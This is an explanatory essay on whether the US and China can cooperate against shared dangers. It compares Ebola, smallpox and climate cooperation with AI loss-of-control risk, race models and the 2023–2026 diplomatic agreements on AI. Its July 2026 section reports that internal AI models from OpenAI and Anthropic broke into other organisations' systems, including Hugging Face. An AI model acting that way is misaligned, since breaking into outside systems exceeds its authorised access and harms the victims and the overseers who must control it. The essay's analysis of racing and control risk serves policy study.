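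The United States quickly funded the Ebola response, providing $887 million by late September, according to Jamaica Observer's *US releases additional $267 million to combat Ebola outbreak* (2026). It also barred anyone who had recently been in the DRC, including its own citizens, from flying to the United States. KFF notes that this was the first Ebola response the United States was not formally coordinating with the WHO, because it had left the agency.

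China did much less than in 2014, when it sent 1,200 health workers and, by its own count, offered about $123 million in aid. This time it sent five specialists in June for a three-month mission, and two more teams followed in July and August. Its direct support for Africa's response had reached $4.5 million by mid-July, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC commends China for support in Ebola response* (2026). Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong said nearly 1,000 Chinese medical workers were already in African countries, but presumably most of them would have been there anyway. Yet China had no less at stake than in 2014. *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (Nyabiage, 2026) describes the affected region as full of Chinese investors looking for gold and other minerals.

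The two countries did both take part in efforts run by other organisations. The Africa CDC listed American and Chinese health officials for its first coordination meeting in May, according to CIDRAP's *New Ebola outbreak hits Democratic Republic of Congo*. The US CDC became joint leader of surveillance and laboratory work in the plan drawn up by the DRC, the WHO and the Africa CDC. China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* reported that in July two China CDC experts, who had both served in Sierra Leone, joined the team that the Africa CDC and the WHO run from Kampala in Uganda. Washington and Beijing had both helped to set up the Africa CDC after the last epidemic, so their cooperation in 2014 was still of some use twelve years later.

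Direct joint work is harder to find. In August the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026) named the governments of the DRC, Uganda and other countries in the region as its partners, but not China. The same week, a Chinese spokesman said that China's newest team would coordinate with the DRC and international organisations, but did not list the United States, according to Xinhua's *China will continue to assist African countries in fighting Ebola* (2026).

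Several explanations fit this case poorly. The disease was the same, neither country could blame the other for it, and neither would have lost a competitive advantage by helping. The presidents were on better terms than at any time since 2017, and they met at the White House in September while cases were rising. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists trade, investment and AI as the areas where that meeting made progress.

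The main change since 2014 was institutional. The United States had dissolved USAID, the aid agency that led its earlier Ebola responses, and let its health partnership with China run down. It also seems to have asked for help differently. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to the president of the European Commission about sharing the work, while his department urged the world in general to do more, according to IANS's *US urges world to do more on Ebola* (2026). In 2014, Rice and Smith had gone to Chinese officials in person and told them what was missing. It is a guess that a similar visit would have worked in 2026, but China's large pledge in October 2014 followed several weeks of American pressure.

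### Soviet vaccine, American director

The United States and the Soviet Union were much worse enemies than the United States and China are, yet they worked together for much longer to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 in protest at American influence there and returned in 1956. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. He quoted Thomas Jefferson in support and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the health policy writer Nellie Bristol, describes what happened next.

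The WHO adopted the plan to eradicate smallpox but gave it almost no staff or money, so little happened for several years. The organisation was busy with a failing malaria campaign that the Americans had backed, and the US government regarded smallpox eradication as a Soviet project. Rivalry was therefore one cause of the delay, at a time when smallpox was killing about two million people a year.

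By the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson wanted to offset the damage the Vietnam War was doing to America's reputation. The United States backed an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967 and supplied its director, Donald Henderson. Soviet officials objected to having an American in charge, but after looking into his record they told him they trusted him. When some batches of Soviet vaccine were too weak, Henderson raised the problem quietly with his Soviet colleagues and they dealt with it. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, most of the vaccine the campaign used.

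The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox even while Moscow was arming North Vietnam against American troops. The work continued through the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the 1973 war in the Middle East, when the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Hostile relations therefore do not rule out joint work on a disease, which makes it harder to argue that the state of US–China relations in 2020 doomed any common effort against COVID-19.

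Fear of smallpox had little to do with US–Soviet cooperation against it, because both countries had already eliminated the disease at home. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the hundreds of cases that arrived each year from India and Pakistan. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year to guard against smallpox, using a vaccine that sometimes caused serious harm. It contributed $32 million to the global campaign, roughly what it would save in two years. Each government also hoped to impress newly independent countries, much as China did in West Africa in 2014.

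The smallpox campaign was coordinated action on the five-level scale, and it was more durable than anything the United States and China have managed. It falls short of the top level because it cost so little and neither side gave up any advantage to the other. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, its victims were easy to recognise, and a good vaccine had existed for over 150 years. Nobody had to share a new technology or reveal an embarrassing secret.

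Bristol gives much of the credit to the WHO, which let each superpower support a world campaign rather than its rival's. She also notes that politicians mostly left the doctors alone.

### Keeping joint work apart from the quarrel

The smallpox study and Smith's essay on Ebola both belong to the CSIS–Brookings project, whose 2025 brief is consistent with Smith's advice to keep joint work separate from the wider relationship. The brief says governments should treat it as normal to compete and coordinate at the same time. It recommends making the case for joint work on the basis of each country's own interests rather than altruism, and suggests working through organisations that belong to neither side. During COVID-19, for instance, Washington and Beijing could not pool their vaccine research, but both gave substantial sums to Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

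In March 2024 the project tried out some of its ideas on farming by bringing American and Chinese specialists and former officials to Bellagio, Italy, for four days to discuss how agriculture could cope with climate change. They agreed on some points about food waste, dry regions and ways to measure farm emissions. It is encouraging that they got on, but none of them could commit a government to anything, so the meeting showed only that such people can still talk.

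The obvious objection is that either government can end the separation whenever it likes. Wang Yi warned the Americans in 2021 that climate cooperation could not stay an "oasis" while the rest of the relationship was hostile, and China suspended climate talks the following August. The project's own findings tend to support the objection. CSIS reports that political relations determine how much room there is for joint work and that leaders have to create that room, which suggests they can also take it away.

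The brief's best recent example has the same weakness. In October 2023 a bipartisan group of American senators pressed Xi to curb exports of chemicals used to make illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. A month later Xi and Biden agreed on closer police cooperation, and American overdose deaths fell over the following year, though probably for other reasons as well. However, the agreement partly restored cooperation on drugs, one of the contacts that China had suspended over Taiwan in August 2022.

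Some American analysts draw a harsher conclusion, which the brief reports without endorsing. They think asking for cooperation is a trap, because Beijing will use Washington's interest in it to win concessions elsewhere. They have a point when only one side badly wants to cooperate. But in the smallpox campaign, the United States and the Soviet Union both had this leverage, because neither could eradicate smallpox without the other. If Moscow had stopped sending vaccine, travellers would have kept bringing the disease into the Soviet Union, whereas China lost nothing comparable by suspending the climate talks.

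So the separation is most likely to last when leaving would hurt the government that leaves. A neutral organisation can add to that harm, because a country that quits also lets down all the other members. This gives some protection when two rivals quarrel, but very little when a government objects to the organisation itself. By December 2026, the United States had left the WHO and was withdrawing from the climate convention.

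## Is losing control of AI the same kind of threat?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating against smallpox partly because each would have suffered if it had quit. People who expect AI to unite Washington and Beijing think the two governments have an even stronger reason to cooperate on it. Some disasters spare one side for a while, as COVID-19 did, but they argue that an AI system nobody could correct or stop would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival, so neither government would benefit from building it first.

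### A prize that could turn on the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want a crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence before China does. Superintelligence means AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Supporters of such a programme assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman grant this assumption and examine what else follows from it.

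A country that lost control of such a system would face an opponent able to overwhelm its own forces. Losing control is also likelier if the assumption is correct, because the advantage could be decisive only if it came suddenly. If progress were slow, the rival would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack the data centres. But sudden progress gives engineers very little time to develop methods of control, and a race tempts governments to move money and staff away from that work. A government that expects a greater advantage from winning the race therefore has more reason to fear winning it. A race could also end in war before anyone finished, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies a crisis over Taiwan as the likely trigger.

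Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their text requires the reverse.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. This condition is easy to meet only because they value beating the rival at a fifth of the value of mutual restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

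Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples leads to the opposite choice. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead, which it would consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement with inspections, which in this example would have to reduce the chance of China building the system from 20 percent to below 10.

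Their argument also works only on people who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, according to The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026). A government that expects gradual benefits has a good deal to lose by holding back, and the argument doesn't show that pursuing those benefits would backfire.

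Two governments that agree about the danger may still distrust each other. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, argues that they do not need trust as long as each understands how badly it would suffer. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that the party believes it can manage Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to find out how Washington controls American companies.

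This is a reasonable guess about what Chinese leaders think. But their wish to survive can also push them to race. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*, Beijing is convinced that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a great power. The same report found that this kind of fear on both sides was leading officials to set aside their worries about the technology itself.

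### Useful and dangerous for the same reasons

Ebola made neither country stronger, so neither gave up an advantage by fighting it. Burning coal makes a country richer, but wind turbines and solar panels produce the same electricity, and China built a profitable industry on them. Advanced AI has no substitute so far. Armies and companies want systems that can plan, write software and work for long periods without supervision, and those same abilities would make a system hard to stop.

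Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, compares AI with nuclear weapons in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Inspectors know roughly where peaceful nuclear power ends and weapons begin, but a single AI model can both speed up research and help to kill people. Nobody can list everything an algorithm can do in the way that inspectors can count missiles.

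Slowing AI would be what Barrett calls mutual restraint, and both countries would give up a possible advantage from the first day. The climate announcement and the Ebola response required almost no such sacrifice. An agreement to slow AI would therefore have to start at the top level of the five-level scale, which the two governments have never reached. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that they will reach it soon. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult.

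No one knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments an unknown threshold was enough to ruin cooperation. Climate scientists can at least measure how fast the planet is warming. Some AI specialists think superintelligence is a few years away, while others, in Sullivan's summary, think AI is a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread. A leading safety researcher at Anthropic, a major American AI company, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at 10 percent. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is.

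### What a low and a high estimate imply

In the two-player game used earlier, a disaster costs each country 100, and a country that races alone gains 10 at its rival's expense. The table gives the average results for a 10 percent chance of disaster if both race, which borrows the Anthropic researcher's figure, and for a 40 percent chance. (His estimate was not about a race between two governments, so the match is loose.)

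| | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Racing alone | +2 | −22 |
| Both race | −10 | −40 |
| Holding back alone | −18 | −42 |

If both governments put the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though that is a high risk. At 40 percent, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least an 8 percent chance that its rival will too. Fear could unite the two countries, but both would have to be far more worried than a researcher whose views already alarm most people.

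The fact that an uncontrolled system is worthless to the winner makes surprisingly little difference to the incentive to race. If the country that races alone keeps its gain of 10 only when no disaster happens, its average result at a 10 percent chance of disaster falls from +2 to +1.2, and it still races. The winner loses the prize only if control fails, so this argument against racing will not persuade someone who thinks failure is unlikely.

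A gain of 10 may also be too small for AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China were to pull away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). If racing alone brings a gain of 30 and the rival loses 30, a government should hold back only if it is about 92 percent sure that its rival will too, even with a 40 percent chance of disaster. Climate negotiators did not face such stakes, because neither country expected the other to defeat it by continuing to emit.

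### When caution costs speed

The game treats safety as all or nothing, but real laboratories choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

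Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity makes winning more valuable, so it lowers safety. Extra teams lower it too, because each team becomes less likely to be the winner whose carelessness matters.

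Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| What the teams know | Maximum enmity (e = 1) | Half that enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The percentages mean little because they depend on an invented value of μ. But the model adds to the simpler game by showing that reducing hostility lowers the risk even if the teams never agree on anything, because a team that can accept its rival's success has less reason to cut corners. If the companies share their governments' feelings, the warmer relations of 2026 might therefore have made AI slightly safer without any deal on AI.

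The number of teams also affects the risk. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is at least 80 percent. The actual racers are companies, several of them American. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that they blame China for their haste, even though the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. In 2014 Obama could order soldiers to Liberia, but an agreement on AI would help only if each government could also restrain firms that are competing at home.

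Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. A leading team that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions than one that knows nothing, even about its own capability. This is a problem for those who hope openness will build trust, as it did in nuclear arms control. But laboratories already know a good deal about their own systems, so the realistic comparison is between the lower two rows of the table, where openness helps if the rivals are not bitter enemies. The model also leaves out negotiation, so teams cannot inspect one another or agree to slow down together. Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could make such agreements harder to reach.

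### Whose laboratory is the danger?

Americans and Chinese blamed each other for COVID-19 after it had spread, but with AI they have begun blaming each other before any catastrophe. American officials worry that Chinese companies publish their models for anyone, including criminals, to download. The Economist reported that the documents accompanying one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the magazine that Chinese concern about safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad".

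Many in China suspect that Americans talk about safety in order to hold China back, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave them some evidence in a September 2026 essay. He called for slower AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress by continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry complaining of "fearmongering" and the state newspaper Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

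Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, explained to The Economist why Chinese strategists distrust deals with a more advanced partner. They remember the unequal treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century, and they worry that an agreement to slow down now might keep China in second place permanently. This is Grieco's worry about relative gains. China has reason to fear a pause that both countries keep, because it would preserve the American lead. The United States would lose that lead if it alone kept the pause, so it has reason to fear that China would not comply.

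Bessent had the second version in mind when he said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress noted that he was objecting to China's likely conduct, not to pausing itself, and hoped that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. Nobody has tested his prediction. Chinese diplomats have suggested a pause, and in April two prominent Chinese experts, one of them a government adviser, told an audience at the US Capitol that the world should regulate and even slow AI. But a country risks little by supporting a global pause while its rival is certain to refuse.

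China's record in climate talks gives Americans another reason for doubt. Diplomats complained to The Economist that China uses dialogue for political gain, citing the climate talks it suspended in 2022. China could do the same with AI talks. It gave up almost nothing by suspending the talks with Kerry, but AI talks might matter more to it. If the Center for American Progress is right that Beijing fears an accident in an American laboratory, China would lose a source of warning by leaving. If Beijing wants the talks mainly for better access to chips, it can leave whenever the Americans refuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety". Doing so would rule out the most obvious concession for a deal that overrides rivalry.

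The two governments may not fear the same thing. Tsinghua University CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. One Chinese safety framework, analysed by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), covers loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is that terrorists will gain that knowledge rather than that an AI system will disobey. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but doubts that China's leaders clearly mean systems pursuing aims their makers never intended. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety*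 (2025) had already warned Western researchers against assuming that the two countries' ideas were converging.

American officials have been vague too. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said the US and China would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Terrorists and criminals are a convenient common enemy because neither government has to admit that its own companies might cause a disaster. The two governments may well cooperate against these groups and still do nothing about loss of control.

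### What changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the attack on the AI company Hugging Face "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like.

The clearest change came at the AI companies. By September more than 1,300 employees of leading firms had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace the development of AI that helps build its successors. That month Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that they were slowing down. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

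Bessent's priorities hardly changed. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and he said much the same in September. By October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he spoke of comparing methods for testing models before release, but as something to do while competing. Washington had also planned its talks with Beijing before July, so the incidents can't have been the original reason for them.

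Xi's warning about loss of control came a few days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement did not prompt it either. Chinese media then gave the story a patriotic slant, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in after American models refused its requests. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that state-led accounts promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought Chinese help. The Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted one expert who blamed America's closed approach to AI and another who called for the two countries to monitor risks together.

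In Britain, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that a few cynics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to advertise its technology. People evidently interpreted the incidents to fit what they already believed, and most governments kept discussing AI in terms of competition. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) was more hopeful, because a Chinese model had helped an American company deal with an American model.

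The incidents may have been too mild. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that real momentum usually comes only "after a tragic accident", such as the one at Chernobyl in 1986. Past epidemics only partly support his view. SARS led to a decade of cooperation, but COVID-19 killed far more people and made relations worse. The effect of an AI disaster on relations would probably depend on where the victims were and whose system had harmed them.

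The two governments might also disagree about whether an incident was an accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that one country may mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, and have very little time to decide. Nobody suspected Washington of ordering the break-in at Hugging Face, because it is an American company. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have good reason to wonder whether Washington had ordered it.

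### Safety work that rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already study AI safety together, much as their virologists wrote papers together in 2020. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner in the field since 2017. It also examined which kinds of technical work governments could safely share. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a dishonest partner the chance to do damage.

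| Area | Example | A danger of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn how the other side protects its data centres |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may bend the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a joint computing centre for safety research | A partner may use it to develop dangerous systems |
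| Evaluations | Testing what harmful things a model can do | Methods that reveal a model's full ability can also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than the other two. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to checking a particular claim. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries photograph one another's territory from the air but limited how sharp the pictures could be. A dishonest partner might hide a flaw in the checking software, so the researchers suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

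Cooperating on evaluations is harder because a good test must bring out the best a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and companies later built that instruction into some products. Sharing such a technique with a rival for safety's sake would also have improved the rival's models. The Economist describes a partial solution in which both countries would agree on common tests but keep the results to themselves.

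A government may also gain by giving safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. By the same reasoning, the Center for American Progress wants Washington to consider publishing research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing in return. A reliable method of control would be more like a vaccine than a cut in emissions, because one laboratory could invent it for everyone. But the rivals would still have to use it, and a laboratory in a hurry might not if it slowed the work.

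Most of this cooperation, like the 2014 climate targets, requires neither side to give up much. Verification could make deeper cooperation possible, because a government that can check whether its rival is keeping a promise to slow AI development no longer has to rely on trust. But in 2025, Bucknall and colleagues reported that methods for verifying the use of computing power were still at an early stage, and that inspectors would also need protection against tampering with the equipment.

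## What have the two governments agreed on AI risk since 2023?

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2024), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the outcome at Woodside as an agreement on "limited cooperation" covering AI, military communication, climate change, drugs and contacts between ordinary citizens.

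### One day in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, and lasted a day. Tarun Chhabra, who was in charge of technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from several technology and planning agencies. Since Beijing chose a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States rather than a technology specialist, it seems to have regarded the meeting as part of that relationship at least as much as a discussion of how AI might go wrong.

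American officials had said beforehand that they did not expect an agreement and would not negotiate limits on American technology. The two governments issued no joint statement. The United States complained that China was misusing AI, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. They talked about meeting again but held no second round while Biden was in office.

The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In 2024 each co-sponsored a non-binding resolution proposed by the other, the American one on safe AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

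### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, by affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*. The Chinese government's account contained the same commitment. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the commitment a big victory for Biden.

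China had changed its position. Two months earlier, nearly 100 countries had attended a conference on military AI in Seoul, which ended with a non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign it. American officials had been pressing Beijing on the same point for months, and Xi's promise to the American president is the clearest case in the AI record of one government changing its position because the other wanted it to.

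The agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control changed China's public position but probably not its conduct. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Edge Singapore. American policy had required human involvement since at least 2022. Each president promised to continue his country's existing practice, and neither offered the other a way to verify it.

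The two governments then seem to have stopped discussing AI risk. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), written in April, found that the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. The administration had shown little interest in international rules of any kind. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

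### Beijing in May, New York in September

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea of a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump wraps China visit*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. But nobody signed anything on AI safeguards, as Stan (2026) pointed out four months later in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

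The new interest came partly from Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group because of its cyber attack capabilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society recalled that Chinese officials at first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure were exposed to them. That gave Beijing a real motive for talking, though it was more worried about how Americans might use a model than about a danger to all countries.

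The talks began in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American side. All three negotiate tariffs, which were the main reason they met. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has AI in its headline but discusses it only in the last sentence, after several lines on trade.

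Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). It was the first under Trump, but the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Either the ministry meant something narrower or the governments had largely started over, with different officials on both sides. Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

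### A line for bad news

That proposal became the alert channel, which the two presidents approved when Xi visited Washington the same week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced it on 25 September. According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

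The Trump administration now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence seem fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, and that they would also speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Because both sides confirmed it, the agreement is better supported than most of what American officials have announced since. It is also about the only kind of AI agreement Trump could have made without contradicting himself, since a telephone line doesn't limit what American companies may build. On 22 September he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he posted,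 "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

Few people outside the two governments know how the line will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments might have to report a model that escapes from a test and does no damage, or only one that breaks into a Chinese system. The published wording does not specify whether a government must report an incident inside its own borders that has not yet spread.

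The governments also have not said who will answer messages on the channel. Bessent negotiated it, so on the American side it might belong to the Treasury, but the White House, the armed forces and a technical agency would each have a claim. China has a similar choice between the economic officials who met in New York, the diplomats who went to Geneva and the agencies that regulate its AI companies. The choice matters because the officials who can judge a technical report may not be the ones who can reach a president at night. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides "had agreed to establish", so it may not have been working by then.

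Earlier hotlines are not very reassuring. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Gao Fu's early calls to Robert Redfield about COVID-19 also made little difference.

AI adds another difficulty because the first people to know of an incident will probably work for a company. The governments learn of it only if the laboratory notices it and reports it quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for fast, shared reporting of incidents. At the same session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's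 promises, and later a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alert, which is the easiest of the three to announce. Without any verification, however, a government that receives no alert cannot tell whether an incident has happened.

### What Bessent promised before Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

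He was describing what he expected to happen. If it happened, it would be the first item on the list with much technical content. Testing is also one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues thought harder to share safely. "Best practices" could mean the methods that bring out everything a model can do, or only general information, such as the fact that a testing department exists.

### Two accounts of one hour

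Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng reports that the meeting lasted an hour, and they also had to discuss tariffs, soybeans, Taiwan and the war with Iran, so they cannot have said much about AI.

Afterwards Trump told NBC that the two presidents had discussed "SI" and agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This account comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) on BigGo Finance, a financial news site that may have translated his remarks out of English and back, so the quotes may not be exact. The headline is firmer than the interview, in which Trump described agreement that some guardrails would be good but named no specific ones.

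The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. His wording of the rule varied slightly in the two remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions", then, in the same sentence, that AI must not act alone in "major military actions". Later he said that a human must be involved before anyone launches a "major military operation".

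Taken literally, a rule about any military decision would forbid warships from letting their guns find and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Several navies already have guns that can do this, because a sailor would be too slow. The rule would also forbid drones that pick their own targets once an enemy has jammed their radio link. Both armies would be giving up something they value. A rule about launching major operations would forbid nothing that either army is known to want. The narrower rule seems much likelier, if only because two presidents could hardly have settled the wider one in less than an hour.

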